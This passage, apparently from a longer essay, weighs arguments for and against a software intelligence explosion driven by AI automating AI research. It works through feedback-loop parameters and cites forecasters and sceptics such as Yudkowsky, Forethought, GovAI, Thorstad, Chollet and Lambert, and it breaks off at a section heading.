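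For r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the total time is 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + …, or about 3.4 years, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings within that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Such a model can describe part of the path well and then break down, for instance because each turn of the loop takes some minimum time.

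Duplicated work makes doublings speed up or slow down more gradually, but it doesn't move the threshold between the two. With φ still at 1, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 2, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises this factor from 0.71 to 0.84, and the series adds up to 6.3 years instead of 3.4. If r is 0.5, the same change makes A grow with the square of time instead of linearly.

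The acceleration can be very gentle with realistic-looking values. The median assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* are a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and an effect of thinking on research effort of 0.5. These put the loop above the threshold, with F at 1.2, but each doubling takes only 3.4% less time than the one before. The doubling time halves only after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement in software. Over any few doublings, this would look like ordinary exponential growth. The later acceleration adds little at first, so if the loop is fast, it is mainly because it was already fast when people and hardware stopped growing.

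The threshold for this fully automated loop is r = 1. The conventional model, as Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes it, therefore predicts an explosion if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research inputs used to produce it.

### What the algebra cannot show

All these results treat φ and r as constants, apart from the two cases where AI help flattens out. Neither has to be constant. The essay with the median of 1.2 also assumes that software has an upper limit, and lowers its estimate of the returns by an equal step with each doubling until they reach zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, they pass 1 after one sixth of the doublings, so the loop accelerates for the first sixth of the way and slows down for the rest. (The way counts in doublings here, so most of the absolute improvement comes after the slowdown has begun.)

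Since φ can rise as well as fall, a single estimate of F describes the loop only at the time of the estimate. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. A value of F above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but it gives little indication of how long the acceleration would last.

The growth of outside inputs, n, may depend on the loop, since revenue from AI pays for chips and researchers. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. A company whose software loop has F below 1 could therefore still see its progress accelerate for as long as the extra revenue bought more hardware.

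Tadepalli notes that A, the level of technology, "has no natural units". Suppose one researcher measures software by A and another by A², so the second records a quadrupling when the first records a doubling. The second researcher will find a φ half as large and an r twice as large, but their product, F, is the same for both. A value of φ therefore means little unless one knows the scale, but the threshold at F = 1 is the same on both scales.

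Taking logarithms makes a bigger difference. If A doubles every year, the logarithm of A rises by the same amount every year, so the same progress is exponential on one scale and linear on the other. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially. Hoffman's linear growth in "intelligence" and an economist's exponential growth in "efficiency" could in principle describe the same machines.

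Defining A as the amount of useful AI work per unit of hardware avoids some of this difficulty, because one can count how many copies of a given model the hardware runs, but the difficulty returns when the copies get better. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* counts a capability gain as a doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. The paper acknowledges that this conversion relies on speculative assumptions.

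Sometimes there may be no way to convert between more researchers and better ones. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students would be enough, doubling A by adding copies is not equivalent to doubling it by making the copies better, and each would need its own φ.

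## The view that the feedback outruns diminishing returns

Some researchers expect the feedback strength, F, to rise above 1 once AI can do all the research, and stay there for many doublings of the software level. They accept that improvements get harder to find, but think better AI will add research effort faster than the difficulty grows.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's argument into a quantitative question. He asked how much extra thinking an AI would gain by using some of its thinking to improve its algorithms or obtain more or faster hardware.

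He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago that Enrico Fermi's team started up in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At first, each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod a little further out, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value, as the pace of progress does in a damped feedback loop. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept rising and doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

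Whether growth sustains itself therefore depends on k, but its speed depends heavily on the delay between generations. For AI, this delay, called the generation time, runs from one better AI to the next. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple illustration, not as evidence about AI.

The case for a k far below 1 starts from the observation in computer science that, on many problems, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If w units of work improve an AI by only the logarithm of w, then 1,000 units improve it by about 6.9. If the AI adds that gain to its original effort and tries again, it gains about 6.91, and further rounds add almost nothing. On this view, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

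Yudkowsky's evidence against this comes from human evolution. If intelligence had such steeply diminishing returns, natural selection would have run into them too, and each gain would have taken far longer than the last. But going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In round figures, *Australopithecus* appeared four million years ago with a brain a third the size of a modern human's. *Homo erectus* followed two million years later with a brain about two thirds the size of ours, and *Homo sapiens* appeared less than two million years after that.

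The comparison is rough, and Yudkowsky himself calls this short form of it "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of how strongly selection was acting. People are also bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was. And much of the change was in brain size, which corresponds to hardware, so the fossils are weaker evidence about a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. They still count against the extreme claim that every further step in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the one before.

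Yudkowsky expects an AI's growth curve to lie well above the human one, because an AI could improve its own equivalents of brain size, neuron speed and neural circuitry. People gained enormously from agriculture, science and computers, but could not use those gains to improve their brains in these ways. This is his response to the view that AI will speed up growth only gradually, which rests on the world economy having grown roughly exponentially for decades even though people constantly reinvest in new discoveries. An AI could also look for ways round whatever slowed it down, which a pile of uranium cannot do. He left the size of the returns as an open problem.

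### A research workforce on existing chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify the argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that an AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and that the amount of hardware stays fixed from then on.

Companies could run such an AI in large numbers, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. According to Forethought, the computing power needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Within a few years, the number of copies would be many millions.

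GovAI made a more recent estimate by a different method. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. GovAI says its estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

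This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Forethought points out that the first such AIs may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, though the computing power needed would fall as efficiency improved. Forethought roughly guesses that the larger workforce would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

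Forethought uses a toy model to explore whether progress would then keep accelerating. In the model, research consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. Each later doubling takes more papers than the one before, because ideas get harder to find. The table shows three versions of the model and the value of r that each implies.

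| Papers needed for each doubling | AIs at work | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 2, 2, … | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 1, 2, 4, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | 1.7 |

This is the textbook case in which φ is 1, so the outcome depends on r. When r is above 1, each doubling of the software takes less than twice as much work as the last. The workforce has also doubled by then, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

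Real software progress also makes AIs more capable. For these gains, φ = 1 is partly a matter of definition, because Forethought converts them into equivalent doublings of efficiency. GovAI distinguishes two cases. If A measures how efficiently a model of a given ability runs, a higher A means more AI researchers, as in the toy model. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a model to a given ability, a higher A means better researchers rather than more of them. In the second case, GovAI has to assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, which it calls "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of r for AI research all use training efficiency, so applying them to the loop requires this assumption.

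Allowing for fixed hardware, Forethought estimates r at roughly 0.5 to 2 and considers an explosion "at least decently likely". Even if diminishing returns slowed the loop, progress could be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation took a month, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this may be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including hardware.

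GovAI calculated how fast an accelerating loop could be. It used averages of past estimates of λ and β, which give an r of about 1.4, and started from a recent doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out the initial jump from the larger workforce, and including it would shorten that time. But the calculation also assumes a λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers working at once make more than twice the progress. If researchers instead duplicate some of each other's work and λ is 0.6, the same r gives a tenfold pace only after about three years.

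The acceleration would eventually end, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Forethought sees no good reason to think this limit lies just above human level. People are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. An AI able to do all AI research will probably also have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

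Long training runs are another obstacle, because some improvements help the loop only after a company has trained a new model with them. But developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a company can train for a third as long and still get the equivalent of ten times the compute. Forethought expects retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

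It is less confident about the supply of ideas. In the past, each increase in hardware may have opened up new ideas that work only at the larger scale, and researchers could pick the easy ones first. Fixed hardware would stop opening up new ideas this way, and returns could diminish more steeply than in the historical data.

### When chips and money join the loop

Davidson's later work with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek lets hardware grow. It models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better algorithms help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. Both also raise economic output, and some of that output pays for more research.

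Feedback loops that would each fade on their own can together sustain growth. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% through AI's work on software, so that each gain is smaller than the last. If the original 1% also leads to better chips and higher revenue, and these improve software by another 0.3%, the further improvement totals 1.1% and each gain is larger than the last.

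An article in World Commerce Review explains that growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar in output. Whether this happens depends on the share of income that goes to labour, how steeply returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chips, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Based on past estimates of the returns to research, the article calculates that AI would have to take over 13% of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. At 8%, growth would already be twice as fast as without automation. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

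The 13% threshold is not comparable with Anthropic's finding that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. The threshold applies to the whole economy, including factories and services, and people still supervised the work at Anthropic.

The threshold is also low because the model combines tasks using the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in which doing more of one task can always partly make up for doing less of another. If AI does 13% of the tasks and all tasks are equally important, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output about sixfold, and output has no ceiling. Under Amdahl's law, doing the same 13% of the work instantly would raise output by only 15%. The authors believe that such bottlenecks are important in reality. Bottlenecks make extra AI labour add less and less to output, but growth can still become explosive if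 AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite, a "singularity", within six years. They present their analysis as a claim about what is possible, and the simulation leaves out bottlenecks. It also includes growth in hardware and output, so it does not show that software alone could produce an explosion.

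### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model called the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model predicted that AI would take over all coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it forecast a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

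Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group now also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

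The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. When the group kept only the model's runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler methods, most of which extend recent trends without further acceleration from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

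A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 or 2028 even without a runaway loop. A 1.7-fold speed-up does not show whether progress explodes afterwards, because a damped loop can produce the same speed-up, as in the earlier example with φ at 0.5. The February date also comes from a model that had just made a large error. Keeping the runs that fit the new figure adjusts the model's settings but would not correct a mistake in its structure.

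In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, even though small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

### Whether many average researchers can replace a great one

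The workforce argument is weakest where it converts better software into a number of researchers. Tadepalli suggests that no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford. If so, 20 million AIs without his ability might speed up routine work but still miss the most important ideas, and doubling their number might add almost nothing.

GovAI accepts that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, but sees this as a reason to expect a stronger loop. If quality matters so much more than numbers, making AIs smarter adds more to research than the proportional assumption implies, and φ could be above 1. The objection is a serious problem for the toy model, in which software progress only adds copies, but a smaller one for a loop in which the AIs also get smarter.

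Some evidence suggests that software progress goes into quality. Forethought notes that companies can use more efficient training to offer the same abilities more cheaply, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or to build a more capable model, as with GPT-4. Developers are generally much more excited by more capable models and tend to use the most powerful one available. If quality matters this much, extra copies of an AI may add little while it falls short of the best researchers, but a great deal once it matches them. This could delay an intelligence explosion and make it more sudden.

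The reply works only if better software raises the quality of AI researchers fast enough on the same hardware. Suppose r is 1.4, measured by training efficiency. If a 1% gain in training efficiency has the same effect as adding 1% more researchers, F is 1.4 and the loop runs away. If the same gain is equivalent to only 0.5% more researchers, F is 0.7 and the loop is damped. If it is equivalent to 1.5% more, even an r of 0.8 gives an F of 1.2.

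## The view that diminishing returns keep progress gradual

Other researchers accept that AI speeds up AI research but expect the feedback loop to stay damped. Since F is the product of φ and r, a sceptic can argue either that r is low because improvements quickly become harder to find, or that φ is low because better AI adds little to research. Sceptics often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence. The history of human research provides evidence about r but little about φ.

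### Growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach human level. But he considers it an unsupported assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than a person's. David Chalmers, one of the philosophers he answers, discusses the possibility of a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and fast progress today is not evidence for growth on that scale.

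Thorstad's example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A model from 1960 extended the trend and reached an infinite population in 2026. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The warning is sound, but software progress does not have to accelerate for long to change a great deal. To show how slow exponential growth can be, Thorstad notes that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that AI software becomes six to ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes three to four years without any acceleration, though how much this would raise intelligence is a separate question. Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the one Forethought and GovAI defend.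 They ask whether software progress would accelerate for a while after full automation, which does not require an AI as far above people as people are above mice.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a related objection under the heading "Speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous". Feedback loops run at very different rates. For example, technology already helps to improve technology, and this has not caused an explosion. Anyone who expects an explosion therefore needs evidence that the loop is fast as well as that it exists.

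Grace also doubts that small differences in brains generally produce large differences in intelligence. Some of what separates people from other apes may mainly help people communicate. Even if one powerful cognitive change separated them, AI researchers might find its equivalent long before or long after AI reaches human level. These points weaken Yudkowsky's appeal to human evolution.

Her argument does not establish whether the loop is fast or slow. There was little to measure when she wrote. The AI Futures Project has since calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up, but that figure is compatible with a damped loop, so it does not meet her demand for evidence.

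### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad finds that other fields show the fishing-out effect, in which researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

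The best-known numbers come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

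Thorstad allows that AI researchers might escape part of this problem. One reason research gets harder is that people must master an ever larger body of knowledge, and AI is good at that. But he calls the fishing-out effect "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would remain whoever did the research. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. Those who expect an explosion mostly agree and include β in their models for this reason, but they disagree about its size.

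Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that progress in understanding intelligence faces a "complexity brake", because each advance shows that the next level of understanding is more complicated. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He thought it would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and he expected none of these in time. AI Impacts objects that the argument is purely qualitative, and that slow progress with a long way to go does not rule out reaching human-level AI by a particular date. Without a detailed understanding of the brain, companies have since built AI systems that do much of their engineering, so slow progress in understanding the brain need not slow AI development.

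The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took up the complexity brake in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He quoted a summary of Allen's case, according to which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are weak evidence, though. François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras and is himself a sceptic, dismisses patent counts because they reflect how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances.

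In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) relies on a broader impression of scientific progress. He claims that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no further from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940. Taken literally, this implies a very low r. If knowledge in physics rose from 1 unit to 2 in the first 50 years, it doubled once while effort doubled 3.3 times, so r was 0.3. In the next 50 years it rose from 2 units to 3, so r was below 0.2. With returns this low, the loop would be damped even if φ were 1.

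But nobody has a unit for the progress of physics, and the result depends on which unit is chosen. Chollet remarks that computers were about a million times faster in 2012 than in 1960, while the stock of algorithms was only a few times better. Measuring progress in computing by speed would therefore give a higher r than measuring it by important new algorithms.

Chollet also simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of resources. Researchers with equal resources arrive one after another, and each takes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries those resources allow. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then models a self-improving AI that makes discoveries, each smaller than the last by a constant factor. Their total approaches a fixed limit, which also limits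 how much faster the AI can work, so its progress falls towards zero.

This conclusion is built into the assumptions. Chollet acknowledges that with an infinite supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. The simulation also doesn't support a constant factor. The second researcher achieves 39% of what the first did, but the third achieves 79% of what the second did, so the decline becomes much gentler once the best discoveries have been made.

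Ramez Naam, a writer quoted by the essayist Gwern, argues that if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But he applies this rule only to the AI, not to the team. If a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, that AI could do twice the work in the same time, and by the square rule its successor would reach about 2.8. The generations after that would reach 3.4 and 3.7 and approach 4. If each generation could build on the work already done instead of starting over, intelligence would rise in a straight line, as in the earlier case where r is 0.5. Naam's rule therefore does give a damped loop, though a stronger one than he describes. Whether difficulty rises with the square of intelligence is an open question.

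### What the Moore's law figures imply

An eighteenfold rise in effort sounds like steeply diminishing returns, but r also depends on how much chips improved in the meantime. The figure covers 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times in that period. An eighteenfold rise is a little over 4 doublings of effort (four doublings make 16). So:

r ≈ 21 / 4.2 = 5

Each doubling of density needed about 15% more researchers than the one before, because 1.15 multiplied by itself 21 times is roughly 18.

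Suppose that chips had done all the research on chips, and that twice the density had meant twice the research effort (φ = 1). Each doubling would have needed only 15% more research than the last, with twice the effort available to do it. If none of the extra effort duplicated other work, each doubling would have taken about 57% as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, density in the model would become infinite in less than five years.

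With φ at 1, rising difficulty damps the loop only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before. Over 21 doublings, effort would have had to rise more than two-million-fold, but it rose eighteenfold. Chip research became much harder, yet a loop with these returns would still have run away. So ideas getting harder to find is not enough to show that a loop is damped.

The same arithmetic affects Thorstad's criticism of Nick Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that Moore's law came from a roughly constant research effort, and inferred that recalcitrance, the work needed to gain one more unit of intelligence, falls as intelligence rises. Thorstad rightly objects that effort was far from constant, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing. But each doubling of density adds twice as many units as the one before. The last doubling in the period added about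 a million times as much density as the first, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit fell enormously. Correcting Bostrom's assumption slows the explosion he argues for but does not rule it out. Thorstad's other objection, that density is not intelligence, is stronger.

### Why the figure does not carry over to AI

An r of 5 for chips does not imply the same r for AI software. Forethought's range for AI research runs from 0.5, where each doubling takes four times the effort of the one before, to 2, where each takes 1.4 times.

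Even for chips, 5 is probably too high, because engineers designed later chips on computers that contained earlier ones, and a count of researchers leaves out that help. In a damped loop that grows steadily, the ratio of software growth to growth in outside inputs is r/(1 − F), and the same formula applies to chips. If each 1% rise in density added 0.1% to research effort, the observed ratio of 5 would correspond to an r of about 3.3. If it added 0.5%, r would be about 1.4.

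The 43-year average may also hide a decline. Thorstad reports that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that new factories cost billions of dollars, and that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end within the decade or think it already has. These limits do not directly stop a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing chips. But software may have its own limits, and measuring r over past progress would not reveal them in advance.

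The biggest gap in the calculation is φ, which it set at 1 to isolate the effect of rising difficulty. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the chip's ability to do research. With an r of 5, the loop would become damped if φ were below 0.2.

### Intelligence that buys less

Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of five uses of computing: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent as a result.

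Part of this pattern arises because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. The feedback loop depends on how much research each additional point makes possible. Suppose that every tenfold rise in the software level, A, adds one point to an AI's score on some test. Then φ is 0.3 if each point doubles research effort, 1 if each point multiplies it by ten, and about 1.5 if each point multiplies it by thirty. The scores would follow the same straight line on a chart in all three cases, so the line can't show whether the loop fades or runs away.

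Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks for evidence that more intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design AI. Chalmers assumes this and calls it the proportionality thesis. In support, he argues that Alan Turing had only modestly more design ability than an average person, yet designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this is a single comparison from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show whether the pattern continues. He also thinks it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing them. Both objections are sound. GovAI assumes a similar proportionality in its calculation and concedes that the assumption is questionable. At the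 other extreme, Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, notes that if design ability grew only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

### Minds and their surroundings

Chollet's later essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, gives a different reason for expecting φ to be low. He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, a culture and a stock of knowledge. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and few cognitive challenges, could not have achieved what a gifted person can today. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve problems on an exceptional scale. Civilisation designs AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people, so a better brain would improve only one component. He compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor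 belt, which does not by itself raise output.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. He argued that people became far more capable than chimpanzees even though both depend on their environments. He also argued that differences among people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design. No one has a brain 100 times as large as normal, or one that runs 10,000 times as fast.

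He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started without any of the knowledge that human players had accumulated over many generations, and surpassed that knowledge in three days. This disproves the general claim that a single system cannot outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. Lambert notes that for systems like AlphaGo, the game was the entire world. Research has no fixed rules, and usually no automatic score for whether a question was worth asking.

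Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI is harder to defend. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and still have computers, but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, because the researchers would have to run smaller experiments. He thinks that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would speed up progress at most fivefold.

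Yudkowsky's numbers are guesses, but even if they are right, they don't rule out Chollet's point. If a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes progress fifty times faster, each 1% of extra speed quickens progress by about 0.57%. If better software raised thinking speed in proportion to A, the growth rate of A would vary as A^(0.57 − β), so progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.57. The GovAI calculation implies a β of about 1, so growth would slow, while the essay with a median β of 0.25 implies that growth would accelerate.

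In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real, but that changing one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. In the model, φ would then fall as AI improved. Yudkowsky responds that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially and did not run out of wheat in the year 1200. This is a good reply to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems improve at best linearly, but steady exponential growth does not show that a feedback loop can produce runaway growth. The central uncertainty is how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments and people.

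The reply is more persuasive about accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has progressed at a roughly constant rate, but he blames human institutions and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist must spend years learning what others already know, whereas an AI's knowledge can be copied. An AI can also work with its software tools directly. If research takes increasing effort partly because people need more training, AI researchers would avoid that part of the increase, and r would be higher for them than historical estimates.

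### Friction among many agents

Lambert bases his case in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) on experience of training language models. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but thinks the loop will lose efficiency as companies put more agents and computing power into it. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

One source of loss is that agents are best at research judged by a single score. An agent can keep lowering a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without harming the model's other abilities. In one of his projects, Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He describes this as a lucky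 find that a search for a higher score would not have led to.

The experiments so far fit this description. Anthropic's agents beat human researchers on a problem that people had chosen and that had a clear score, while the models that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of a newly published technique. But the range of research AI can do is expanding, and Lambert himself expects it to progress from writing low-level code to choosing model designs and running smaller experiments. He doubts only that it will then find ideas that open up new approaches, and evidence about today's models cannot settle whether it will.

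He considers the number of agents a bigger problem. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. At 300 tasks in an eight-hour day, a person has about a minute and a half to think of each one and check the result. OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday is at the low end of this range, so it does not test his prediction.

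Agents could instead supervise other agents, but Lambert expects them to have the same difficulty. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas worth trying and each agent picks one at random. A hundred agents would try about 95 different ideas, and 1,000 agents would try about 632. Ten thousand agents would try practically all 1,000, so that tenfold increase in agents would add only 58% more ideas. If the agents favoured the same few ideas, they would duplicate even more work.

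Friction affects whether the loop is damped only if it grows with the number of agents. If half of all AI work were always wasted, every stage would take longer, but the exponents in the equation, and so the threshold, would stay the same. Duplication that grows with the number of agents lowers λ, and therefore r. For example, if human researchers have a λ of 0.6 and β is 0.43, r is 1.4. If AI copies duplicate more of each other's work than people do and their λ is 0.4, r drops to 0.93, and the loop is damped even if φ is 1. An estimate of r based on human research would not include this drop.

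A practical reply to the example of the 1,000 ideas is that agents can avoid repeating each other's work by sharing a list of what each is trying, and they can exchange information much faster than people can. To make this point, Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters, and he attributes their defeat to the difficulty of combining many human minds through speech. But the game also supports Lambert's view, because thousands of weaker players could not match one stronger player.

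Lambert also mentions company politics, since people will keep deciding which projects get scarce computing power, but he thinks this has only a minor effect on the rate of progress. The way companies divide their chips, which he discusses in his 2025 essay, is stronger evidence. If a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, he argues, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. This counts against very large immediate returns, but not against an explosion later, because AI has not yet taken over the research and customers' payments help to buy the chips.

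His expectation of roughly linear progress already looks doubtful for 2026. Since early that year, the error of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of code has been falling much faster than before, although larger training runs may account for much of the speedup.

### Which arguments survive

Ideas get harder to find in almost every field that economists have examined, but without a value for r, we can't tell whether this will keep progress gradual. Neither Allen's brake nor Chollet's account of scientific progress gives a reliable value. Thorstad's warning against assuming that a period of acceleration will continue indefinitely still holds, even for a loop that starts above the threshold.

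The sceptics' best remaining arguments concern φ and λ. Nobody has shown that better software raises research effort proportionally, or that thousands of similar agents duplicate no more work than people do. If r is 1.4, as in GovAI's calculation, any φ below about 0.71 keeps the loop damped, so the sceptics' case does not require a tiny φ.

Gradual progress could still be fast. If r is 1.4 and φ is 0.5, software progress would settle at about 3.3 times its pace without AI help, as long as staff and hardware kept growing as before.

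## The view that progress surges and then levels off

On the intermediate view, AI help makes progress several times faster for a while, and then some limit ends the acceleration. A loop that runs on a fixed stock of hardware has to end, because no algorithm will ever get an expert's performance out of a pocket calculator. The important questions are how fast progress gets and how capable AI becomes before the acceleration ends.

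### A simulated surge

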